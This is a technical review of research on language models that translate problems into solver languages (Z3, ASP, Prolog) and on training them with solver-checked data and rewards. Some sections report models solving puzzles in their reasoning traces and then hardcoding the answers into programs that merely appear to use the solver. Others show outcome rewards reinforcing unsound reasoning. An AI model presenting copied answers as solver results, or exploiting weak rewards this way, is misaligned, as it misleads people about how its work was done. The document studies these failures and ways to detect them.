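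A round trip through English tests a single formalisation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had models formalise 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, translate the formulas back into English, and formalise that English again. Z3 then checked whether the two formalisations were equivalent. For an independent comparison, a small language model estimated whether each original rule and its back-translation implied each other. By this estimate, rules that failed Z3's check had changed meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed.

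However, Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formalisations can agree and still be wrong. For example, if the first formalisation omits the condition on Cy, an accurate back-translation will omit it too, and so will the second formalisation. Z3 will then find the two formalisations equivalent. Catching this error requires comparing the original English with the back-translation, which no exact procedure can do.

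Mohammad and Sheikh instead test a formalisation by its consequences. A language model reads the text and proposes statements that should or should not follow from it, and a prover checks which of them follow from the formalisation. For the seating plan, "Bob is not in chair 1" should follow and "Cy is in chair 3" should not. On 2,183 pairs of mathematical statements and Lean formalisations, some with deliberate errors, this method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful formalisations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3%, and Lean's own check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2%. The method still relies on a language model to read the text and translate the test statements, so a misreading can affect the test too.

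Combining several checks helps because they miss different errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a judge, a back-translation, a numerical test and a check for statements that hold trivially. The judge is still a weak point. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores, and the judge did not flag the error.

### When formalising helps, and when its errors are predictable

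Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, measured how much these errors can reduce accuracy. Five models from early 2025 answered questions from four benchmarks, once by reasoning in words and once by writing SMT-LIB for Z3. Two of the benchmarks, ProofWriter and FOLIO, were also used to test LINC. ProntoQA questions, like those in ProofWriter, include every premise, and StrategyQA questions require outside knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in words, then with Z3.

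| Model | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 41 → 75 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 73 | 68 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49 → 67 | 98 → 90 | 90 → 56 | 72 → 54 |
| o3-mini | 89 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 95 → 50 | 78 → 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81 → 58 | 100 → 45 | 93 → 60 | 83 → 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 → 49 | 99 → 74 | 93 → 52 | 86 → 78 |

The large gains are all on ProofWriter, and they went to the two models that scored lowest there when reasoning in words. These models had trouble with the deductions, which Z3 could do for them, and the premises were explicit enough to translate. ProntoQA also has explicit premises, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on it fell by 55 points with Z3. On FOLIO, every model did worse with Z3. On StrategyQA, a model has to supply the facts itself, and Z3 cannot check whether they are true. Newer models translate better, so these losses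 would probably be smaller today, but formalising still helps only if it prevents more reasoning errors than it adds translation errors.

The same study tested whether a model's uncertainty can reveal which formalisations are wrong. It scored each signal of uncertainty by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Token entropy, which measures how unsure the model was about each token, scored between 0.52 and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3, the only model that gave access to token probabilities. Entropy can be high because the model is unsure about a variable's name, even when it isn't unsure about the logic.

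Ganguly and colleagues therefore looked at the structure of the programs. They sampled several SMT-LIB programs for each question, parsed them with the language's grammar, and counted how often the model used each grammar rule. If a part of the grammar can expand by rules with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The entropy is 0 if every program uses the same rule, and 1 bit if half use one rule and half use another. The overall score is the average of these entropies, weighted by how often each part occurs. For example, the study uses the sentence "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed", which leaves open whether mathematics students also have to work hard. If a model uses one reading in some samples and the other in the rest, its programs differ in structure.

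This measure scored 0.93 for o3-mini on ProofWriter, but that result rests on very little data. Every score from the grammar-based measures in that test is a multiple of 1/186, as would happen with one wrong program and 93 right ones. On the same benchmark, the measure scored only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which made many more errors. Checking whether Z3 gave the same verdict on that model's different programs scored 0.74. On StrategyQA, grammar entropy scored 0.74 for o3-mini and 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3. A trained combination of all the signals scored 0.76 to 0.79 in these three larger tests, which is good enough to decide which programs a person should review first, but not to certify any of them. The signals would also miss an error if the model misread a sentence the same way every time, because it would show no uncertainty.

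### Solving the problem before writing the program

A program can give the right answer even when the solver did not find it. Reasoning models write a long trace of their thinking before they write code, and they may solve the problem in that trace.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* examined 2,000 such traces, and the programs that followed, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The models worked on 100 problems from each of four datasets: scheduling a meeting, planning a day of visits to friends in different places, zebra puzzles and BlocksWorld. They wrote either plain Python or a formalisation for a solver, using PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3 code for the rest. The prompts for Python and Z3 instructed them to let the program solve the problem.

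The study counted a passage as solver-like if it assigned, tested or ruled out values of the unknowns. In the seating plan, "Cy cannot be in chair 1, so try chair 2" is solver-like, while "use one integer per person" is part of formalising the problem.

Such passages appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, they included a complete answer. They often used more tokens on larger problems. On the problems about visiting friends, they used 3,873 tokens per trace for the smallest third of problems and 10,971 for the largest third.

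Most of the 1,791 programs that ran did not use this work and searched independently. The other 163 (9%) took some or all of the answer from the trace. The table illustrates each kind of program with the seating plan, and shows how the real ones did when the trace's answer was wrong.

| Kind of program | In the seating plan | Programs | Correct when the trace was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the trace's answer | Prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
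| Fixes part of the answer | Adds "Bob is in chair 2", then searches | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steers the search | Tries the trace's answer first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | States only the conditions in the text | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

An independent search could correct a wrong answer, but 37 of those 84 programs printed the same wrong answer as the trace, probably because both were based on the same misreading. When the trace's answer was right, all four kinds of program were correct at least 93% of the time, so checking the output does not show which kind produced it.

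Models copied answers into their programs less often when they used a real solver. All 47 programs that only printed an answer were in plain Python. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of them for problems about planning visits to friends, where the search is difficult to write in Python. With Z3, none of its 100 programs for the same problems only printed an answer, but 14 still fixed part of the answer in advance.

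Accuracy did not differ measurably when models did more of the solving in their reasoning traces. Among traces for the same problem, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of solver-like text was associated with a 0.7-point change in accuracy, well within the margin of error. The researchers could not rule out that working through a problem helps a model write code that runs.

### Hiding the values

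The researchers tried three ways to stop this behaviour, including adding warnings to the prompt and putting five problems in one prompt. The warnings reduced it by about a quarter and nearly eliminated GPT-OSS's printed answers, but some of its programs still followed an order of visits the model had chosen in the trace. Putting five problems in one prompt cut the solver-like tokens per problem by 62%, but also shortened the rest of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

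The third method was to hide the values. The researchers replaced every name, time, place and duration with a placeholder, and the program received the real values only when it ran. The seating plan might become "Person1 sits to the left of Person2, and Person3 is not in chair C1". If C1 is 1, Person1 must take chair 1, but if C1 is 2, Person1 could also take chair 2. A model that does not know C1 cannot work out the answer in advance, but it can still write the constraint:

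```python
s.add(person3 != VALUES["C1"])   # the number arrives at run time
```

Solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy did not fall, and may have risen slightly (by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +5.9). GPT-OSS's Python programs for visiting friends improved most, from 66% to 82% correct. In nearly half of the problems it newly solved, its earlier program had reused something from the trace. However, Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, at least partly because it discussed possible unusual values that it could not see.

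The placeholder test covered only Qwen and GPT-OSS on the two scheduling datasets, where values are easy to separate from the structure of the problem. The whole study included only models with visible reasoning, because closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude return at most a summary. Another language model, Gemma 4, produced the labels. A human annotator agreed with 94% of Gemma's labels on 110 paragraphs, but the checks on whole programs were smaller, and in some of them the annotator could see Gemma's evidence. The exact share of copied programs is therefore less certain than the finding that most traces contain solving and most programs search independently.

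### Consequences for measuring transfer

A correct output from a solver-based system does not show that the model formalised the problem. Suppose training raises a model's score on examination timetabling problems when it can call Z3. The model may have learned to write better constraints, or it may have become better at working out a timetable in its reasoning trace and copying it into the program. The second skill is likely to fail on larger timetables, where the search in words becomes too long. Training can even teach a model to make solver calls that contribute nothing to the answer.

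Running the same program on new values can show whether it encodes the rule or only prints an answer. If Cy's forbidden chair changes from 1 to 2, a program that encodes the rule still returns a valid seating, while one that only prints an answer returns the old seating, whether or not it still fits. Evaluations that use placeholders for the values make this check automatically. They do not test faithfulness, because a model can still omit a constraint that contains a placeholder.

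A model that solves problems in its trace also gets some practice in searching during training, even when Z3 is available. An outcome reward makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including that search. If the model later reasons better without a solver, this practice could be part of the reason. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on ordinary problems and another on the same problems with the values hidden, then comparing the two without a solver.

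## Training on solver-checked examples

A small model that often writes invalid or unfaithful SMT-LIB gets little benefit from Z3. Supervised fine-tuning could teach it to write better programs, but that requires problems paired with valid, faithful programs, and few such pairs exist. Some researchers create pairs by generating the problem and the program together, so the two match by construction, but the problem texts tend to be uniform. Others have a stronger model attempt existing problems and keep the attempts that pass a solver's checks. Those problem texts are more natural, but no solver can confirm that the programs are faithful to them.

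### Problems and programs from one template

Fedoseev, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) used the first method for Z3 in *Constraint-Based Synthetic Data Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning*. They noticed that the tools language models usually call are poorly suited to counting problems, such as finding how many seatings meet a set of conditions. They used the grammar of SMT formulas to generate problem statements paired with Python programs that call Z3. Models fine-tuned on these pairs wrote more accurate Z3 programs and improved at mathematical problems more generally.

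Coppolillo, Calimeri and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Answer Set Programming*, did this on a much larger scale for ASP, the rule-based language with default negation. They wrote templates for nine basic tasks and filled them with random words to make 3.7 million pairs. One template asks for the transitive closure of a relation, meaning everything reachable in one or more steps. Filled in with "road" and "reachable", for instance, it would give a program like this:

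```
reachable(A,B) :- road(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- road(A,C), reachable(C,B).
```

The base model, Gemma 2B, wrote no valid ASP. After training, 89% of its programs were correct on 9,000 test prompts. The test prompts used words that were not in the training data but followed the same templates, so the result shows only that the model can put new names into familiar programs.

Two further tests changed more than the words. In one, another language model rephrased each prompt 21 times. The researchers trained their model on 20 of the versions and tested it on the last, and it got 92% right. In the other, each prompt combined two basic tasks, and accuracy was 99%. But the model in that test was a fresh copy of Gemma trained on 3.5 million examples of the same three combinations, so the result doesn't show whether a model that has learned the basic tasks separately can combine them. General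 models needed no special training for the basic tasks. On one prompt per task, with five attempts each, GPT-4o from 2024 was always right, while the fine-tuned model failed every attempt at one of the nine tasks.

The solver can also supply only the puzzles and answers, while a larger model writes the explanations. *PuzzleClone* (2025) encodes existing puzzles as SMT-based templates, generates new versions and uses them to teach small models the reasoning of large ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 14.4 to 56.2 on puzzles of this kind. On seven other logic and mathematics benchmarks, the largest gain was 12.5 points.

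### Learning to write programs but not to repair them

In *NeuroProlog*, Zunjare and Hsiao (2026) trained models to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Prolog. Most of their data came from GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, for which 7,476 Prolog solutions already existed. They added 310 more solved problems and 200 entries that explain a mathematical concept and define it in Prolog. They ran every program through an interpreter before training.

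At test time, a model could revise a failed program up to three times. The table compares each model before and after training on the full data. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct answers | Programs that ran | Correct among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 80.3 → 85.5% | 97.0 → 99.3% | 83 → 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.9 → 88.3% | 90.0 → 93.0% | 94 → 95% |
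| Qwen3-8B | 66.8 → 64.5% | 72.9 → 77.1% | 92 → 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.5 → 27.1% | 66.5 → 57.9% | 32 → 47% |

GPT-OSS improved mostly because more of its programs ran, so it learned something closer to a format than to mathematics. Qwen3-8B learned the format too, but its answers got slightly worse. Before training, 8% of Qwen3-8B's programs ran on the first attempt, and it repaired 71% of the failures. After training, 70% ran on the first attempt, but it repaired 24% of the failures. The training examples were all finished programs, so the models got no practice in reading an error message and fixing the cause.

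All four models were more accurate, by 0.4 to 5.2 points, when trained with the extra 510 examples than when trained on the GSM8K programs alone. Transfer to harder problems was weak. On 239 competition problems from MATH-500, the three models that had improved on GSM8K solved about six, five and two more problems than before, and Qwen3-8B solved 23 fewer.

### Checking a program one clue at a time

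Checking a complete program gives only one result for many lines of code. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, checked each line as the model wrote it. Their method needs only puzzles with known answers, with no example programs:

1. The model writes ASP rules that generate every possible arrangement.
2. It reads one clue and writes five alternative translations.
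3. The solver runs each one together with the program so far.
4. If the known answer is still among the solutions, the translation is accepted. If the answer has disappeared, or the solver reports an error, it is rejected.
5. The process continues with the next clue, from up to two of the accepted translations.

This works because each constraint in these puzzles can only remove solutions. Suppose the known seating is Ann, Bob, Cy. If the model puts Ann to the right of Bob, that constraint rules out the known seating, and the mistake shows up when the solver runs. But if the model translates "Cy is not in chair 1" as "Cy is not in chair 2", the known seating is still allowed. The check in step 4 would accept this wrong translation, as well as one that rules out nothing.

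The researchers kept only clues for which the model had produced both accepted and rejected translations, since these were hard enough to be useful. They obtained 1,546 examples with Llama-3.3 70B and 1,060 with Qwen3 32B from 50 small puzzles, and fine-tuned each model on its own accepted translations. Two 8B models wrote too little valid ASP to generate their own data, so they trained on the Llama-3.3 70B examples plus an equal number from Coppolillo and colleagues' original dataset.

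The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved before and after training. The larger puzzles are from GridPuzzles, a benchmark not used in training that also includes some puzzles of the training size. The last column again uses small puzzles, but with a sequence of six prompts that other researchers designed for them.

| Model | Small puzzles | GridPuzzles | Small puzzles, six-step prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
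| Llama-3.3 70B | 31.1 → 55.4 | 8.0 → 16.8 | 56.8 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.6 → 23.0 | 18.2 → 21.9 | 51.4 → 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0 → 21.6 | 0 → 8.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 → 24.3 | 0 → 12.4 | 31.1 → 24.3 |

For Llama 70B, better prompts helped about as much as training, and the two together helped most. The small models' new skill depended heavily on the format. Llama 8B learned to solve a fifth of the puzzles when it translated one clue at a time, as in training, but still solved none with the six-step prompts. All four models improved on GridPuzzles, which are larger puzzles of the same kind, so the result is evidence that the training transfers to larger puzzles but not that it transfers to new kinds of problem.

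The solver can also choose between translations at test time, when the answer is unknown. Each partial program gets a score of 1/M, where M is the number of solutions left, with deductions for errors, contradictions and too many solutions. With this search, the trained Llama 70B solved 66.8% of the small puzzles. A simpler version raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 39.2% to 55.4% without any training. Stricter translations score higher, so the search can catch a constraint that rules nothing out, but it may also select a translation that rules out too much.

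Stronger models need less of this training. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) gave models one hour, an empty file and access to a solver to write the ASP rules for answering questions about images. Three of the four frontier models reached 100% on CLEVR, a set of questions about scenes of simple shapes. Fine-tuning is therefore mainly a way to get similar skills from models that are cheap to run.

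### Filtering a stronger model's traces

Qwen3-8B learned to write Prolog from finished programs, but not to repair it. One remedy is to train on the whole exchange with the solver, including failed calls and the fixes, as Ganguly and colleagues did in *Sequent-Prover*, published in October 2026.

At each step, the teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, could either send a complete SMT-LIB script to Z3 and read the result, or finish with an answer. It never saw the correct answer. A trace, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt, with the model's reasoning, its scripts and Z3's responses.

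The teacher could fail often, because only its successes became training examples. If it produces an acceptable trace with probability p, then k independent attempts contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.2, that probability is 49% for three attempts and 83% for eight. The researchers sampled three traces for most problems and eight for some of the hardest.

Nearly all the training problems came from three benchmarks, with 1,000 problems from each:

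- **AR-LSAT**, which contains puzzles from law school admission tests. The teacher was right in all three attempts on 48% of these problems.
- **FOLIO**, the expert-written logic problems that LINC also used (74%).
- **ZebraLogic**, a set of zebra puzzles (90%).

A small, hand-picked set from five other sources, several of them about verifying programs, added variety.

A trace passed the acceptance test if it met all of these conditions:

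- The final answer was correct, and the model had finished properly.
- At least one script ran and got a verdict from Z3.
- The script was not trivial. The filter rejected scripts that were empty, for example, or that asserted only things like "true".
- The script was grounded in the problem, meaning that at least a quarter of the problem's content words appeared somewhere in it.

The grounding condition would reject the trivial seating-plan program, which states only that Bob sits in chair 2, because it contains almost none of the puzzle's other words. But the filter also counts words in comments, so the same program would pass if the puzzle were pasted in as a comment. A script that left out "Cy is not in chair 1" would also pass if its final answer was still right. The filter therefore removes scripts that have little to do with the problem, but it does not show that the remaining scripts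 represent the problem faithfully.

The test sorted the traces into three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Passed every condition | 10,785 |
| Silver | Right answer, but weak support from the solver | 464 |
| Rejected | Wrong, unfinished or malformed, or no use of the solver | 2,995 |

Another 63 traces failed for technical reasons, bringing the total to 14,307. On AR-LSAT, many rejected traces kept calling Z3 without finishing. On FOLIO, the teacher often translated the premises inconsistently or confused "false" with "uncertain". A few rejected answers were correct but in the wrong output format.

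### Imitation, then preferences

The researchers first fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the gold traces. Each trace contains text written by the teacher, along with verdicts and error messages from Z3. The researchers masked Z3's output, which means they left it out of the training loss, so that the models would not learn to write the solver's responses themselves. The models still read that output during training, so they learn to react to it.

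Preference training came next. Each pair had a gold trace and a silver or rejected trace for the same problem. For a trace τ, let r(τ) be the log-probability under the current model minus the log-probability under the model after imitation. DPO then minimises

−log σ(0.1 × [r(better) − r(worse)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the better trace gains 5 and the worse one loses 5, the loss falls to 0.31. Silver traces are useful here because their answers are right, so the pair teaches the model to prefer better use of the solver.

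### Large gains for the small model

The evaluation covered 37 benchmarks and 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each. Every model, including the base models, had access to Z3, so the differences in results come from training, not from adding a solver. The evaluation does not measure how much the solver contributes, because no model was tested without it.

| Model | Correct per attempt, before → after | All-of-four: base | After imitation | After preferences |
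|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6 → 97.0% | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9B | 94.8 → 97.7% | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27B | 99.1 → 99.5% | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

The 4B model gained 27.7 points in all-of-four accuracy, about nine-tenths of it from imitation. The 27B model had little room to improve, and imitation alone made it slightly less consistent.

The 4B model also used Z3 more efficiently. It made 2.5 calls per attempt, down from 4.1, and the share of calls that returned an error fell from 41% to 19%. The share that returned `unsat` rose from 12% to 35%, which suggests the model was proving claims by refutation more often.

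Part of what the model learns is basic fluency in SMT-LIB. In one example, the base model wrapped its solver call in the wrong format, so nothing ran, and then used its remaining turns to try different logic names. The change in another example goes beyond fluency. The premises of a FOLIO problem imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the question is whether Rockie is a turtle. The expected answer is "uncertain", because no premise says that a rabbit cannot be a turtle. The base model added that premise itself and answered "false". The trained model added it too, but then found that both "Rockie is a turtle" and its negation gave `unsat`. It concluded that its premises contradicted each other, removed the ones it had added, and answered correctly.

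This is a useful way to debug a formalisation, but the correct answer also depends on one of the benchmark's conventions. In the earlier problem about Harry and *Walden*, GPT-4 failed because it did *not* add an obvious fact. A model trained on FOLIO can learn which facts its authors expect people to supply, but that knowledge may not help much elsewhere.

### Which parts of the training mattered

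Ganguly and colleagues also trained variants of the 4B model and compared them on five benchmarks that supplied no training problems. Three are about spatial relations and two about logical arguments in prose.

| Training | Correct per attempt | All-of-four |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 40.7% | 12.6% |
| Full traces, without the triviality and grounding checks | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| Full traces, all checks | 58.5% | 40.9% |
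| The same, then preference training | 60.3% | 43.9% |
| The same, then more imitation instead | 59.1% | 44.0% |

Training on answers alone gave far worse results than training on examples that showed how the teacher used the solver. The triviality and grounding checks made almost no difference to accuracy, though they might still improve the programs. With the same amount of computation, more imitation training did as well as preference training on all-of-four accuracy, so the benefit of the second stage may come mostly from training for longer.

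The table has no row for the base model, so the 28-point gap between training on answers and training on full traces is hard to interpret. Training on answers alone may have made the model worse by teaching it to skip the solver. The main results can't supply the missing baseline, because their scores don't match the table's. In the main results, the model trained on full traces had 67.0% all-of-four accuracy on the three spatial benchmarks. Together with its scores on the school and law school tests, this implies an average of at least 49% on the five benchmarks, not the 40.9% in the table. The ablation probably used different problems or settings, so its rows can be compared only with each other.

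### New problems and new benchmarks

No test problem appeared in training, but some were of the same type as the training problems, such as zebra puzzles. The table separates the two main sources of training problems for which scores are available from groups of benchmarks that supplied no training problems. It gives all-of-four accuracy before any training and after both stages.

| Test problems | 4B | 9B | 27B |
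|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarks used in training* | | | |
| AR-LSAT | 3.5 → 56.0% | 23.5 → 64.0% | 78.5 → 92.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 12.0 → 71.5% | 41.0 → 79.0% | 82.5 → 96.5% |
| *Benchmarks not used in training* | | | |
| Spatial relations (3) | 37.2 → 70.8% | 70.7 → 77.7% | 91.2 → 92.3% |
| Arithmetic (6) | 69.1 → 96.4% | 94.5 → 97.3% | 99.3 → 99.4% |
| Inference and multiple choice (12) | 68.8 → 95.3% | 88.7 → 96.0% | 99.3 → 99.5% |
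| Free-form questions (4) | 84.1 → 97.1% | 94.9 → 98.9% | 100 → 99.5% |

The 4B model clearly improved on benchmarks it had never trained on. It also made large gains on RuleTaker (39.5% to 98.5%) and ProntoQA (44.5% to 95.5%), although both, much like FOLIO, test whether a model can work out what follows from stated rules.

For the larger models, the gains were more concentrated on familiar benchmarks. Training eliminated 63% of the 27B model's failures on AR-LSAT and 80% on ZebraLogic, but only about 13% on the spatial benchmarks, where it also had room to improve. Imitation alone lowered its spatial score from 91.2% to 85.8%, and preference training then raised it above its original level. Imitation barely changed the 9B model's spatial score, which went from 70.7% to 71.2%.

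A model can improve on a new benchmark without getting better at formalisation. The 9B model's score rose from 84.5% to 99.0% on WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking which of two things a sentence refers to. Z3 has no common-sense knowledge, and the training data contained little. The model may simply have become better at using the tools, stopping at the right time and giving its answer in the expected form. Training on equally well-formed traces from tasks that need no constraints would be a useful control. If it produced the same gains on arithmetic and multiple choice, those gains would have little to do with learning to formalise.

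### New ability or more consistency

Before training, the 4B model solved 4,660 problems in all four attempts, 2,379 in only some attempts and 215 in none. After training, it solved about 87% of the second group (roughly 2,060 problems) in every attempt, but only about 90 problems from the third. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time.

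However, many of the questions are multiple choice, so a right answer may have been a guess. Someone who guesses among four options gets at least one right in four attempts 68% of the time. The middle group therefore probably includes problems that the base model got right only by guessing.

To compare training with extra sampling, the researchers drew up to 16 attempts from the 4B model before and after training. They used 180 problems from six benchmarks, two of which had been used in training. They also had the base model review and revise its own work.

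| Method | Attempts | Correct per attempt | At least one right | All right | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 65.7% | 84.8% | 39.5% | 111,000 |
| Base model | 16 | 65.7% | 91.1% | 13.9% | 444,000 |
| Base model, revising its work | 4 | 77.2% | 92.8% | 57.2% | 219,000 |
| Trained model | 4 | 86.9% | 94.8% | 74.3% | 67,000 |
| Trained model | 16 | 86.9% | 96.7% | 57.2% | 267,000 |

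The "all right" column falls with more attempts because any model is less likely to get 16 correct answers in a row than four. A majority vote is a fairer way to use extra attempts. With 16 attempts, the base model's majority vote was about as accurate as the trained model's with four, though it used 6.6 times as many tokens. So for many problems, the base model's most common answer was already right, and training made that answer more frequent and reduced the tokens needed to get it. Revision without training produced about half of the gain per attempt (11.5 of 21.2 points).

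The evidence for new ability is strongest where the base model could barely use SMT-LIB. On AR-LSAT, the base model had an all-of-four score of 3.5% and wrote scripts that never got past their syntax errors, while the trained model used data types and tested each answer option separately. But a model might learn some of that from a prompt. Ishay and Lee's short guide to ASP, for example, more than doubled the number of large logic grids that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved. Ganguly and colleagues compared training with three other prompting methods but not with a guide to SMT-LIB, so some of the 4B model's apparent new reasoning may be knowledge of the language that a few pages of reference material could supply.

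## Rewards computed by a solver

The small models in *Sequent-Prover* learned mostly by imitating a stronger model, which had to solve the problems first. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt instead of a stronger model's solutions. A solver can compute three kinds of score, each with different requirements for the training data.

| What earns the reward | What the training data must supply | What the reward can miss |
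|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | A label, meaning the known answer | Faulty reasoning and lucky guesses |
| A formula equivalent to a reference | The reference formula, in the same variables | A formula that only states the answer, if the problem has one solution |
| Valid steps | The premises in the solver's language | Mistakes in those premises |

The first two are outcome rewards and the third is a step reward. Generated puzzles can supply all three. A law school question usually comes with only a label, so either a person or the model has to write the premises as formulas.

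### The equivalence check

Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, trained a small model to write the conditions on a program's inputs that make it run slowest. For the sorting algorithm QuickSort with three inputs, their reference formula is

in0 ≤ in2, in1 ≤ in2, in0 ≤ in1,

which means that the inputs are already in order. A model might write the shorter in0 ≤ in1, in1 ≤ in2 instead. A comparison of the two texts would mark this wrong. The equivalence check uses two solver calls, each of which looks for values that satisfy one formula but not the other:

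```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const in0 Int)
(declare-const in1 Int)
(declare-const in2 Int)
(define-fun ref () Bool (and (<= in0 in2) (<= in1 in2) (<= in0 in1)))
(define-fun att () Bool (and (<= in0 in1) (<= in1 in2)))
(push 1)
(assert (and ref (not att)))   ; fits the reference only
(check-sat)                    ; unsat
(pop 1)
(push 1)
(assert (and att (not ref)))   ; fits the attempt only
(check-sat)                    ; unsat
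(pop 1)
```

The first call finds nothing because the reference contains both of the attempt's inequalities. The second finds nothing because in0 ≤ in1 and in1 ≤ in2 together imply in0 ≤ in2. The formulas therefore have the same solutions, and the attempt earns the full reward.

Now suppose the model writes the reference but leaves out in0 ≤ in1. The first call still returns `unsat`, since removing a condition cannot exclude a solution. The second returns `sat`, with values such as 2, 1, 3, where neither of the first two inputs is larger than the third but the inputs are not in order. Together, the two results show that the formula is too permissive. A reward could give partial credit when only one call returns `unsat`. Koh and colleagues give none, whereas Sun and Meel reward a formula for its logical similarity to the reference.

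The check works only if both formulas use the same variables. If the model called the inputs a, b and c, the solver would treat them as unrelated to in0, in1 and in2, and both calls would return `sat`. Renaming variables is easy, but different encodings are harder to handle. A seating plan with nine true/false variables can be as faithful as one with three integers, but the solver cannot compare the two without extra formulas linking their variables. A model trained with this reward therefore learns the reference's encoding and gets no credit for an equally good alternative.

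The check is also a poor test of formalisation when a problem has only one solution. With the extra condition "if Ann sits in chair 1, Bob sits in chair 2", the only valid seating is Ann, Bob, Cy. The formula "ann = 1, bob = 2, cy = 3" is then equivalent to the full list of conditions, so a model that solves the puzzle in its reasoning trace and writes down only the answer would get full marks. Problems with many solutions, such as the sorted inputs, do not have this weakness.

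### From scores to a training signal

Koh and colleagues give 0.1 for output in the required format and a further 0.9 for an equivalent formula. They train with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same problem, and sample 16 attempts each time. Suppose all 16 are well formed and four are also correct. Four attempts then score 1.0 and twelve score 0.1, so the mean is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. The advantages are

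- correct attempts: (1.0 − 0.325) / 0.39 ≈ +1.73
- incorrect attempts: (0.1 − 0.325) / 0.39 ≈ −0.58

Let A be an attempt's advantage and ρ its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a correct attempt, raising ρ increases the objective only until it reaches 1 + ε, which stops a few successes from changing the model too much in one update.

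If all 16 attempts are well formed but none is correct, they all score 0.1 and provide no training signal. This happens often when the base model is weak. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, only 15% of groups of 16 will contain a success, compared with 81% if it solves the problem once in ten. This is one reason to teach a model the solver's language by imitation before starting reinforcement learning.

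The small format reward can matter more than its weight suggests. Suppose no attempt is correct, but eight of the 16 are well formed. The scores are 0.1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1 and −1 by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages would be the same if the eight attempts had scored 1.0. The model can therefore be trained as strongly on format as it would be on correct answers before it gets anything right, and early gains may come mostly from format. Training a comparison model on the format reward alone would show how much of the gain format explains.

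### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

An outcome reward reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any mistaken step that happened to lead to the right answer.

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 problems from ProverQA, a generated set of logic problems with formal premises. They kept only problems whose answer was true or false, so a guess had a good chance of being rewarded. When they rewarded correct answers and format, accuracy on hard problems rose from 46.0% to 91.3%. However, only 22.0% of attempts combined a correct answer with sound reasoning, up from 9.0% before training. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger language model, judged whether the reasoning was sound.

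Chen and colleagues then had the model write each step in a fixed structure, with a conclusion in formal logic, the statements it depends on, and the rule it uses. A prover checked every step. An attempt scored 1 if the answer was correct and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was correct but a step failed, and 0.1 if the answer was wrong but the format was right.

| Reward | Hard problems: correct | Hard problems: correct and sound | New, harder set: correct | New, harder set: correct and sound |
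|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Answer, format and steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The step reward barely changed accuracy on the hard problems but more than tripled the share with sound reasoning. The format changed along with the reward, so some of the improvement may come from having to write out each step and its premises.

### Rewarding new deductions

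A model rewarded for valid steps can earn reward by repeating facts it has already established. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (September 2026) addresses this with SPRING, a method that gives credit for a step only if it adds something new.

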